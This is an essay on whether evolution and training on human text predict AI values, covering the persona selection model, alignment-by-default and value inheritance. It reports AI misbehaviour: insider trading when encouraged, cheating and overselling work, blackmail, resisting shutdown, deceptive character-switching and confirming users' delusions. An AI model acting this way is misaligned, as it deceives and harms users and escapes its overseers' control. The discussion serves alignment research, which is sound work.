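Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, denies that evolution ever optimised humans for fitness in the way that an engineer might optimise a program to classify pictures. On his account, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours something. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose a single gene sets their colour and comes in a light and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies, so 100 moths carry 200, and in this case 120 are light and 80 are dark. The breeder lets only those moths breed that look pale to him, and each passes on 100 copies. The next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. To get the fitness of each version, one divides the copies it leaves by the copies it started with:

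- light: 5,400 / 120 = 45
- dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was aiming at paleness, and the two numbers measure how much he favoured it. The light version is fitter, but it would be strange to say that he was aiming at fitness. The arithmetic is the same if hungry birds do the choosing.

The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see in English cities, and dark moths became common. When the pollution fell, light moths took over again. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote. Once all the surviving bacteria are immune, they lose the toxin and then the antidote, after which making the toxin is an advantage again. Sotala concludes that humans never had a single target that they could have abandoned.

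He also thinks contraception is a poor example. People could always limit their families, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers tend to have few children because young children are a burden to them, while farmers tend to have more because they can put children to work. So people have long wanted children for their own sake, and still do, but weigh that desire against others. If that is right, selection for caring about children produced creatures who kept caring about them as they became more capable. An AI that had learned to care about human welfare might also keep caring about it as it became more capable.

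One commenter accepted most of this biology but rejected the conclusion, arguing that the favoured behaviour also changes in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against other versions of itself may win with a tactic until its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that such a program is always rewarded for winning, so every reward pushes it in a consistent direction, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of competing drives.

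The commenter's more important point was that the analogy doesn't depend on new drives, because an old drive can have completely different results when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that their ancestors had. In the same way, an AI's unchanged drive might lead it to please people while they can switch it off, and to do something else once they can't. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the smallpox campaign and probably cheered. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations that well, we would have little reason to object.

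Another commenter pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with almost no effort or expense, yet hardly anyone tries. This is good evidence that men don't want to maximise their fitness, but Sotala had never said that they do. Sperm banks didn't exist on the savannah, so selection could not have favoured a desire to donate to them.

Much of this dispute depends on how one describes the target. A participant in the same discussion cited an experiment in which researchers trained a program to steer a mouse through a maze to some cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, as training had reinforced, even though the researchers wanted it to reach the cheese. Sotala may well be right that minds tend to keep the wants that selection or training strengthened. That is reassuring only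 if training strengthened care for people, rather than something that accompanied it, such as a desire for their approval.

He accepts a weaker version of the analogy, that an AI's good behaviour in one context gives no assurance of good behaviour in a very different one. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. His critic found the weaker version alarming enough.

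### Two levels of learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to treating gradient descent as the counterpart of natural selection. Gradient descent works directly on the network that people will use, whereas selection changes genomes, which build brains that then do their own learning. If a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers a conservative guess, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In that time selection makes one small change to the balance of genes in the population. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost, apart from what humans pass on through culture. No developer would train an AI by letting a learner make a billion updates without supervision, deleting it, and then slightly adjusting the design for the next one.

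Pope therefore reads the story about sugar as two separate training runs on different data, not as one system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. Nobody grew up on the savannah and then moved to a modern town. People who drink diet cola learned their tastes in modern surroundings, with brains much like those of their ancestors, so it is no surprise that their tastes turned out differently. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he adds that being better than evolution takes very little.

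Pope compares people who draw lessons from evolution to engineers who fear that their cars will explode because cars made by a company called EVO-Inc. exploded. But insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Once the engineers know this, they can learn nothing more about their own cars from the explosions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if the makers of the world's best cars had been using landmines as hubcaps, he would want to know, because it would affect how far he trusted carmakers in general. The point about separate training runs did not reassure him either. He argued that if a mind's values depend so heavily on its training data and conditions, developers who change both for every new and more capable model should expect surprises. He also argued that if humans had turned out to pursue fitness consciously and consistently, we would surely take that as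 encouraging about AI, so the fact that they didn't must be at least somewhat discouraging.

The rule for updating on evidence shows what he and Pope disagree about. Let H be the hypothesis that powerful training processes generally produce minds with unintended wants, and let E be the observation that humans don't want fitness. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

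Pope regards the mismatch between human values and fitness as an easily predicted result of evolution's two levels, which would make E almost certain whether or not H is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives H a probability of 30% and thinks E was 95% likely if H is true and 90% likely if it is false. E then raises the probability of H only to 31%. If E had been just 50% likely with H false, the probability would rise to 45%. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence unless the two likelihoods are exactly equal, but it is very weak evidence if Pope is right about the mechanism.

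Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone understands the mechanism well enough to say. Many animals pass on more than genes: they teach their young, hand on useful microbes, and leave behind structures such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when it performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, and these neurons seem to support learning by imitation. If animals could already pass on a fair amount between generations, an increase in that amount may not be what set humans apart. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been culture itself, as a second evolutionary process in which ideas competed to spread. One reader thought this argument missed the point, because growing up behind a dam does not give a beaver its parents' knowledge of how to improve one.

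Kulveit's criticism weakens Pope's account of why human abilities grew so fast more than it weakens his account of values. Even with teaching and imitation, no animal starts life with its parents' trained brain. But if ideas underwent their own selection, then human values have a source that genetic selection did not control, and AI may be acquiring one too. Pope sees more risk when AIs keep refining their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from values compatible with ours. Kulveit also notes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every species except humans, which supports the worry about capable minds in particular, although humans are the only example.

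Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that evolution and gradient descent are very different, but they think the difference makes things worse. They explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A complete guide to when lying is advantageous wouldn't fit, so natural selection had to use simpler means, such as producing people who to some degree really care about honesty. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly, so it could store the complete guide.

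The same capacity can also be a reason for hope. A genome cannot contain a concept as complicated as human welfare, but a trained network can, and it has many such concepts before it has any settled motives. Training may attach the motives to those concepts or to detailed knowledge of what the network can get away with. Which of these happens depends partly on what the trainers reward, and not only on the network's capacity.

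### Dogs, and the choice of reward

A 2026 LessWrong post argues that training resembles selective breeding much more than natural selection. Breeders decide where animals live and which ones reproduce, and developers likewise choose the text for pretraining and the tasks and rewards for post-training. For example, people bred dogs from wolves to get along with humans. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond to the sight of a human face with a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression. Breeders largely got what they wanted from dogs, so it would be unfair to call dogs a failure for not maximising their genetic fitness.

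Training also gives developers some advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network in the direction that helps. Developers have an advantage over parents as well. Parents have to work against some of a child's innate drives, because it can feel good to hit or humiliate somebody. Developers can decline to reward cruelty, and they could even reward better conduct than any human manages consistently.

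The post acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A dog with superhuman intelligence, for example, might want owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could. In making such owners, it might ignore the existing humans, alter them by force, or kill them. The affection breeders selected for was good enough for animals that could not redesign their owners. The author also notes that gradient descent sometimes causes abrupt changes of character that humans don't seem to undergo after a few rewards, and that nothing can replace studying the models themselves.

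Developers choose what to reward, but they still don't choose the motive behind the rewarded behavior. If a breeder removes every dog that bites, the remaining dogs may be gentle, or they may be afraid of the breeder. Developers can also reward the wrong thing. The post mentions models that confirm a distressed user's delusions, and traces this to training that rewarded replies people enjoyed.

A critic of the breeding comparison says it leaves out the most worrying part of the original analogy, the jump from few options to many. Breeders see their dogs in the conditions the dogs will live in. But nobody can give an AI the chance to take over the world, watch what it does, and then decide whether to allow it. The critic compares this to testing a possibly disloyal general by giving him one battalion at a time. His conduct with one battalion doesn't show what he would do with the whole army.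 A staged opportunity for a coup wouldn't help much either, because he probably wouldn't believe it was real.

Others think careful selection could go a long way in spite of this. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has guessed that if the smartest people who were still friendly kept running the breeding, it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. The philosopher William MacAskill notes that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI widely, look inside it, shape its behaviour in fine detail and train it away from seeking power. Defenders of the book answer that these methods help only with problems that become apparent in time, and that the book's case rests on the problems that don't. This is a fair reading of the book, but it means the case depends mainly on the claim that serious faults will stay hidden from people looking for them,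 not on the analogy. That claim needs evidence about AI, and evolution can't supply it because nobody was looking for faults as humans evolved.

### Faithfulness and goodness

The question so far has been whether a mind stays faithful to whatever selected or trained it, which is separate from whether its values are good. The two questions are easy to confuse with AI because people hope the trainers are aiming at something good, so any departure from that aim sounds like a departure from goodness. Human values show how much faithfulness and goodness can differ.

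| Human value | Did it help to spread genes? | Do people generally prize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Love of one's own children | Yes | Yes |
| Hostility to outsiders | Often | Much less than they used to |
| Love of an adopted child who is no relation | Hardly | Yes |
| A taste for sucralose | No | Few people care either way |

A man perfectly faithful to natural selection would spend his spare time donating to sperm banks and feel nothing for a child who didn't carry his genes, unless the child was useful to him. Nobody wants people to be like that. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* points out that parents love adopted children, friends die for each other, and Gandhi tried to serve everyone whether or not they served him in return. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that kindness towards everybody seems to run somewhat against the straightforward direction of selection.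 So the history that serves as a warning about unfaithful minds also shows that a process with no aim produced values we treasure.

In a forum exchange that appears in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Robin Hanson asks Yudkowsky whether the universe was terribly lucky to come up with human-like values. Yudkowsky answers that it was no real coincidence, because people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them. His answer is an objection to the argument that a process like evolution could produce such values again.

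Any species that evolved to reflect on its values would probably find much to admire in them. If lions could do philosophy, a male who approved of killing other males' cubs might marvel that blind nature had produced such a good custom. We would therefore expect to admire our own values whether blind processes usually produce kindness or almost never do, so our admiration is almost no evidence of how often they produce it. An AI judging its own values would be in the lion's position. We would be judging the AI's values from outside, so we could not count on liking them.

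The other products of natural selection are a better sample, and most animals show no concern for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that even intelligent aliens might lack it. A species that was good at arithmetic before it lived in large groups might have evolved to care about others in exact proportion to shared ancestry, and never developed a broader sympathy that could extend to anyone. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think human kindness depended on particular features of the primate brain, including an overlap between imagining another's pain and feeling one's own, and later on particular turns in history. For instance, they doubt that slavery would have ended as it did without the Christian belief that God made all human beings.

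All of this suggests that we could not count on an unguided process to produce human kindness twice. But training is guided, at least in part, by people who already have these values and can recognise them in a model's behaviour. A kind model would therefore be less of a coincidence than kind apes were. Evolution's poor record with lions shows what happens when nobody is choosing for kindness, so we can't use it to estimate how often people will succeed when they are.

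The analogy still supports two conclusions despite these objections. First, a mind can understand what shaped it and not care. People have known about natural selection since Darwin, and hardly anyone has responded by trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. So when a model can explain in detail what its developers want from it, that alone is no reason to believe that it wants the same. Second, a drive can match its intended result for a very long time and stop matching it when new options appear, so good behavior with few options is limited evidence of good behavior with many. The analogy doesn't establish how likely this is with AI, how large the mismatch would be, or whether developers would notice it first.

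Faithfulness also matters more for an AI than it did for humans. Humans lost nothing worth keeping when they drifted away from fitness, because there was nothing good about fitness itself. If developers aim at honesty and care for people and a model drifts away from that, most of the values it could end up with are worse. This gives asymmetric trust some support. The human drift has already happened, and we like much of where it led, whereas an AI's may be still to come. But the support is limited, because humans are also still gaining new technology for pursuing what they want. The people who invented Oreos had only flour, sugar and fat to work with, and humans with the powers that Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AI would have far more.

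## The argument that models inherit human values from human data

Natural selection had no record of human morality to work from. A language model starts with an enormous one, because people wrote nearly everything it learns to predict, and they filled it with praise, complaints, promises and excuses. Value inheritance, the idea that a model takes on these values and doesn't just learn about them, is therefore a common reason for expecting AI to turn out better than the evolution analogy suggests. The argument has five steps:

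1. Human text is full of values.
2. A network can't predict this text well without representing those values.
3. So it has concepts such as honesty and harm before it has any settled motives.
4. Post-training attaches motives to concepts that are already there.
5. The result is an AI with broadly human values.

The first three steps are fairly secure. Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth, and how much reassurance "broadly human" should give anyone.

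### What prediction requires

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) defends the first two steps. If a character in a story says, "You promised to pay me back by Friday," the reply may be an apology, an excuse or a denial that there was any promise, but all of these assume that promises bind the people who make them. A network that had not learned this assumption would predict replies that nobody gives. A crude post declaring that taxes are dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a network learns from millions of such posts what people resent and how others answer them.

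Pretraining also seems to capture how people behave, not only what they recommend. The essay describes a March 2026 study that compared models before and after post-training on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. When players played repeatedly and could reward or punish each other for earlier moves, the models with only pretraining predicted human choices better, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better on games played once, where people act more as game theory recommends. This is a single study, but it fits the idea that models learn a wide range of human conduct in pretraining and that post-training narrows it.

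The essay then suggests that a system whose skill consists in using norms may be incapable of indifference to them, but this doesn't follow. A con man has to understand promises as well as his victims do in order to cheat them. Good prediction requires a network to represent what a promise commits people to, but it doesn't determine whether the network will act on that knowledge.

### Concepts before motives

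In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that human values can't be very complicated, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. They also thought that an AI that learned morality first would want to help its makers keep it moral as it became more powerful.

Carlsmith defends a more cautious version of this argument. Pretraining comes first and consists largely of human text, so a model has to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of fitness until quite recently.

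Carlsmith grants that a mind can understand a concept without being moved by it, an objection that people in the field shorten to "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares raised it against Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). He expects AI to predict easily what people want, but to care about things that match what people want only under the conditions of its training. He thinks the match will end when those conditions and the AI's own abilities change, and gives the invention of contraception as an example.

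But humans learned about fitness only after they had their drives. A model has the concept of honesty before post-training gives it a consistent way of acting, so training can use the concept. Human evolution is therefore poor evidence of what happens when the concept comes first.

Still, having the right concept early doesn't ensure that training will use it. A pretrained network has the concept "what is true", but it also has "what the listener will believe", and human text is full of characters who care more about the second. If Carlsmith is right, a model's motives should be more recognisable than the evolution analogy suggests, but whether they are good will depend on which of its concepts training selects.

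### How post-training might choose a character

The fullest account of the fourth step is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published at Anthropic in February 2026. They compare a pretrained network to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters. Even without further training, such a network can serve as a rudimentary assistant by writing the assistant's next lines in a document that looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. Anthropic researchers did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The network was still only predicting text, but the samples made a helpful character's reply the most likely continuation.

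Marks and colleagues don't present the idea as new. The blog Astral Codex Ten had already explained that when a chatbot says it likes a user, the network is predicting how a certain character would answer. If the character were Darth Vader, the chatbot would threaten to destroy the user.

According to the persona selection model, post-training leaves this basic arrangement in place and fills in one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, by specifying its personality, preferences and beliefs. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so a network trained to give a certain reply also shifts towards the sort of character who would give it.

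In the strictest version of this view, the shift follows the rule for updating on evidence:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × probability that this character would give the reply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pretrained network assigns some probability to each of three characters. One is conscientious, one is a flatterer who agrees with whatever the user says, and one is defensive and hates to be wrong. The network is then post-trained on three conversations in which the user points out a real mistake and the assistant admits it. The conscientious character and the flatterer would each admit the mistake 90% of the time, and the defensive one 20%. In a fourth conversation, the user is mistaken and the assistant politely disagrees. The conscientious character would do that 80% of the time, the flatterer 10%, and the defensive one 90%.

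| Character | Before post-training | After three admitted mistakes | After the polite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 30% | 50% | 88% |
| Flatterer | 30% | 50% | 11% |
| Defensive | 40% | 1% | 1% |

The examples of admitted mistakes nearly rule out the defensive character, but they can't distinguish the conscientious character from the one that merely looks good, and a thousand more examples of the same kind wouldn't either. To get the conscientious character, developers have to think of cases in which the two would behave differently. This is a more precise form of the objection about knowing and caring. A flatterer and an honest person can both know what honesty is, and the training examples may or may not distinguish them.

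Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also seems to create a few things that pretraining did not supply. But they expect gradient descent to reuse existing characters where it can, since a network that can already portray people with many different goals needs only small changes to portray a particular helpful one. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

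### Evidence and predictions

Some of the evidence comes from patterns of activity inside networks that correspond to concepts. The patterns researchers find in a pretrained network mostly still work after post-training. For example, certain patterns are active when a network processes text about sycophantic or secretive people, and artificially strengthening these patterns makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found a direction in this activity that separates the Assistant from characters unlike it. The same direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent humans in Assistant-like roles. However, researchers may recognise concepts carried over from human text more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

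Models also behave in ways that nobody would train into them on purpose. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example of what a rogue AI might want. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so it most likely came from text that people have written about dangerous AI. This is inheritance from human data, but of a human fear about machines.

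If the persona selection model is right, dangerous AI behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, not from drives that no human has imagined. Training an AI on one narrow habit should also change other behaviour that goes with the same kind of character, a prediction that several experiments have tested. The theory also affects how developers should train an assistant to keep some instructions private. They can train it to say that it can't discuss them, because training it to claim that it doesn't know of any would teach the network that the Assistant lies.

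The Assistant knows that it is an AI, so Marks and colleagues also worry that its role models include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. They want to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is quite direct evidence for value inheritance, because the content of the text still affected conduct after post-training.

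### The actor and the part

A sceptic can argue that a model that writes kindly need not be kind, just as a program that writes convincing drunken speech is not drunk. The Cosmos Institute essay considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not thereby a saint. Cosmos Institute replies that a network trained on the full range of human moral life has absorbed the structure that makes post-training possible. This explains why developers can get a model to behave well, but it doesn't answer the objection that the good behaviour may be only a performance.

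A better reply is that kindness, unlike drunkenness, is largely a matter of what one does. An actor can't become drunk by slurring his speech, because drunkenness requires alcohol in the blood. If he played a generous man all his life, to everyone he met and with his own money, the people he helped would have little to complain about. We don't credit ordinary actors with their characters' virtues because they stop acting when the play ends. So the objection has force only if a model contains something that could stop playing the part, or play it badly on purpose.

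Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, gives a reason to doubt that pretraining alone gives a network human values. People predict what others will do separately from deciding how to act themselves, and they imitate others when they want to. A pretrained network outputs the text it predicts, with no built-in division between predicting and wanting. It can produce a kind reply because it predicts one, without any further motive. This is no longer strictly true once the network is trained on rewards. Byrnes also thinks the most powerful future AI will learn more like brains than like language models, and that Pope and Belrose's argument would not apply to it. The argument for value inheritance has the same limit, because an AI that did not learn its behaviour by predicting human text would not get human values this way.

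People often picture a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. The RLHF Book, an online text about post-training, recounts a March 2023 exchange about this picture. A LessWrong user asked why there had to be a real creature underneath, and whether there might be only more masks. The writer Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Both can be right, since whatever does the acting need not have aims of its own.

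Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and they set out several possibilities.

| View | What might pursue goals besides the Assistant | Does understanding the Assistant tell you how the model will act? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with alien goals | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that decides which character to play | Not always |
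| Actor | Another humanlike character, who is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor stays faithful to the part |
| Narrative | The plot of a story in which the Assistant appears | Not always |
| Operating system | Nothing | Yes, apart from technical failures |

The router is the least familiar of these, and Marks and colleagues give an example of how it could deceive people. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know about them, so a developer who checked only whether the characters were honest would find nothing wrong, even though the user gets a false impression of what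 information the system has.

The evidence on which view is right is mixed. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format. It produced formatting code instead, as though the request had come from the middle of a computer file. A hidden agent with steady purposes would probably behave more consistently. But in another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences,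 or just that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle much either way.

### Alignment by default

Other defenders of inheritance argue from how models behave rather than from a theory of characters. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), says that models learn during pretraining what is good and bad, and that a little further training pushes them into a "good attractor", a state they tend to return to. He thinks existing methods will probably be enough, and that each well-behaved model can help supervise the next.

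Much of Garriga-Alonso's evidence concerns whether models do what their developers and users intend. In one test, an AI trading agent learned of a coming merger from a colleague who also warned it about insider trading. Another colleague then told the agent that everyone was counting on it, and it bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent had correctly guessed what its managers wanted but would not say. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions strongly encouraged them.

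He takes these results as good news, and they are good news for control over AI. But they are weak evidence that the model has good values, because it did insider trading almost every time the boss approved, and someone who objected to insider trading would not. The test suggests that the model is good at working out what people want, which it can certainly learn from human text. An AI with only that skill would be about as good as whoever gave it instructions.

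Garriga-Alonso also considers the objection that AI has not tried to take over only because it is too weak. He answers that models too weak to take over are also too weak to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, where nobody has yet seen them scheming to do so. This answer depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026) warns that strong pressure from rewards can make the reasoning less readable and less faithful, so his answer may be weaker for newer models than it was in 2025.

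### How narrow the target is

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the argument in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that it doesn't help much. They compare it to hoping that a million monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting every typing error to the nearest real word, makes success astronomically more likely, but the monkeys still have no realistic chance. In their view, a complicated tangle of machinery drives a model, and human concepts may get caught up in it, but the model won't pursue them in just the way we mean. As a sign of this, they mention models that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. They add that most ways of giving an AI a preference for something we care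 about would still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

Monkeys typing at random are a poor comparison for training, because nobody corrects them as they type. Gradient descent adjusts a network after every batch of text, and by the end the network can write a passable imitation of *Hamlet*. The number of ways to miss a target is weak evidence of how often a guided process will miss it. This doesn't answer the claim that an AI's values must be precisely right, but that claim depends on what the AI is for. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that reshaped the world according to them, but he doesn't think anyone needs to build such an AI.

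Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count only the evidence that supports their view. If strange behaviour in a new situation shows that a model's motives are alien, good behaviour in a new situation should count against that conclusion. As of November 2025, he had seen AIs deceive people and resist being shut down, but mostly for reasons a human can follow, such as being helpful, finishing a task or surviving. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that a model's motives would look alien if we really understood them, and he finds some published transcripts of models' reasoning creepy.

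### Whose values the text contains

If models inherited human values from human data, they would also inherit our tendency to lie, bully and betray each other, which people have written a great deal about. Cosmos Institute accepts this, saying that models inherit "all of us", not just the best of us. Its essay cites critics who report that leading models oversell unfinished work and cheat on tasks that are hard to check. The institute replies that employees and students do the same when they have too much to do and too little supervision. This is a good explanation, and it suggests familiar remedies such as better review and better incentives, but it is less reassuring because a more faithful copy of humanity would include more of this behaviour.

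The essay also describes an Anthropic study that found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponding to emotions. When researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Anthropic traces these patterns largely to pretraining. So a model can learn from human text how desperate people act, and act the same way, without having experienced hunger or fear.

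The text also represents some people much better than others. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) note in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* that 93% of OpenAI's training text was English. They asked an OpenAI model from that period to answer questions on matters such as religion, abortion and respect for authority as a person of a given age, sex and nationality. They then compared its answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey by how traditional or secular they were, and calculated how much of the variation between groups within each country the model's answers could explain.

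| Country | Share of variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 57% | 1.78 |
| Germany | 41% | 1.45 |
| Japan | 8% | 2.18 |
| Vietnam | 4% | 0.79 |
| Nigeria | 1% | 0.31 |

The two columns measure different failures. For Nigeria, the model was roughly right about the country as a whole but failed to capture how young and old people, or men and women, differ. For the Czech Republic, it got many of these differences right but portrayed the country as a whole as much too traditional, as it also did with Japan. So the model was not simply attributing secular Western opinions to everybody.

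The model is long out of date, and Benkler and colleagues tested only its knowledge of people, by measuring how well it could portray them. They did not measure which values its ordinary assistant character acted on. But the result matters for the second step of the argument, because a network can't inherit values that hardly appear in its training text. People in Lagos or Hanoi therefore have less reason than people in Chicago to assume that "human values" in such a model would include their own. Post-training could make up for some of this, or it could add the raters' preferences.

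Pretraining data depicts kind people, cruel people and many in between, and it represents some cultures better than others. The values a model inherits therefore depend heavily on which examples and rewards people choose for its training. If the finished assistant is decent, those people deserve much of the credit, and trusting the model partly means trusting them.

### Whether the character would survive

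Marks and colleagues based their account on models that had learned most of what they knew from text. Developers have since been increasing the amount of training on rewards, such as rewards for code that works. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that a small amount of such training may still select among characters, but a large amount favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not any human would do it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that rewards alone can produce very capable behaviour. Networks that began with random numbers and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so they had nothing humanlike to inherit.

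*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) assumes that the persona selection model is roughly true and argues that personas will still fail to make superintelligence safe. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so a network trained to become one will have to extrapolate from the character it has. People who became far more intelligent would revise their values as they learned, through a process that the author admits to understanding only in outline. Training on rewards is a different process, and there is no reason for it to arrive at the same values. The essay compares reward training to growing up by doing endless programming and maths problems in return for heroin and electric shocks. In a comment, the author compares the two processes to one person throwing paint at a wall in the dark and a friend later shooting an arrow at the same wall and probably missing the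 paint.

One reader replied that humans who chose to become superintelligent would have no good examples to follow either, so the essay compares a specific method for AI with an unspecified, ideal one for people. Another expected no sudden change when a model becomes superintelligent. This reader thought the traits that training has strengthened will mostly persist, and that the danger is a character that only pretended to be good and stops pretending once it has power. A third suggested that personas need to last only until AI is about as capable as human safety researchers, who do appear in the training text, and that such AI could work out how to make its successors safe.

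Another reply is that this kind of training often generates many attempts at a problem and reinforces the best ones, so it reinforces only what the existing character might have produced with luck. Suppose that a ruthless trick appears in one attempt in a million, and that training keeps the best of every 64 attempts. Even if the trick always wins, at most 64 in every million winners will contain it. But if the network learns to match the winners and the process repeats, the limit rises to about 0.4% after two rounds and 26% after three. The reply is therefore much less reassuring about heavy training than about light training, because the effect of selection compounds with each round.

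Marks and colleagues are also uncertain. They have not seen their account become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think characters might matter less if developers train AI for work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. However, each generation of AI leaves behind text about how AI assistants behave, which gives later models a ready-made character to adopt. The case Marks and colleagues make is strongest for models that mostly do what people have done before, in words people would use.

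### What inheritance would need for each kind of trust

Inherited values can most easily support trust in a model's conduct, because that kind of trust doesn't depend on whether the model cares about honesty or only plays someone who does. The model does have to show the same character in all the cases where people rely on it. Later training must not erode that character, and nobody must deliberately remove it. Deliberate removal is a practical concern because Cosmos Institute reports that a surprisingly small amount of further training can strip out what post-training added. The evidence is fairly good for everyday tasks but weakens as tasks become less like anything in human text.

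The argument justifies the judgement that a model's values are good only if its fourth step holds in a stronger form. The training examples would have to distinguish a good character from one that only seems good to raters, including in cases the developers didn't think of. The character's values would also have to govern what the network does, with no router or unfaithful actor working against them. A model today could meet both conditions, but good behaviour in familiar cases can't establish either, since a flatterer would pass the same tests.

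Trusting a model as a sovereign, an AI that nobody needs to be able to correct, would require all of this to stay true through training far beyond human ability, without anyone checking. As the model learned, its values would also have to develop in ways that people would endorse if they understood them. Human text contains no example to copy, because nobody has ever held permanent power over everyone and used it well.

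## What innate drives and childhood contribute

The people who wrote the text that models learn from had felt hunger, shame and affection long before they could write. A model learns from their words without having had these experiences. One defence of asymmetric trust rests on this difference. It holds that humans are decent because evolution gave them specific mechanisms for caring about each other, and that training on text doesn't install them. The defence works only if human decency depends on such mechanisms and nothing in a model's training can serve the same function.

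### Why people wince

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that wincing at someone else's pain began with our ancestors' need to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ancestor already had one much like everybody else's. Selection therefore favoured using one's own brain to simulate other people's, by pretending to have their knowledge and wishes. The pretending was never fully separate from real feeling, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

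A network has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It also can't predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to a robot arm, which needs no blood because it is made of metal and runs on electricity. Similarly, an AI might predict people very well without having any reaction like a wince.

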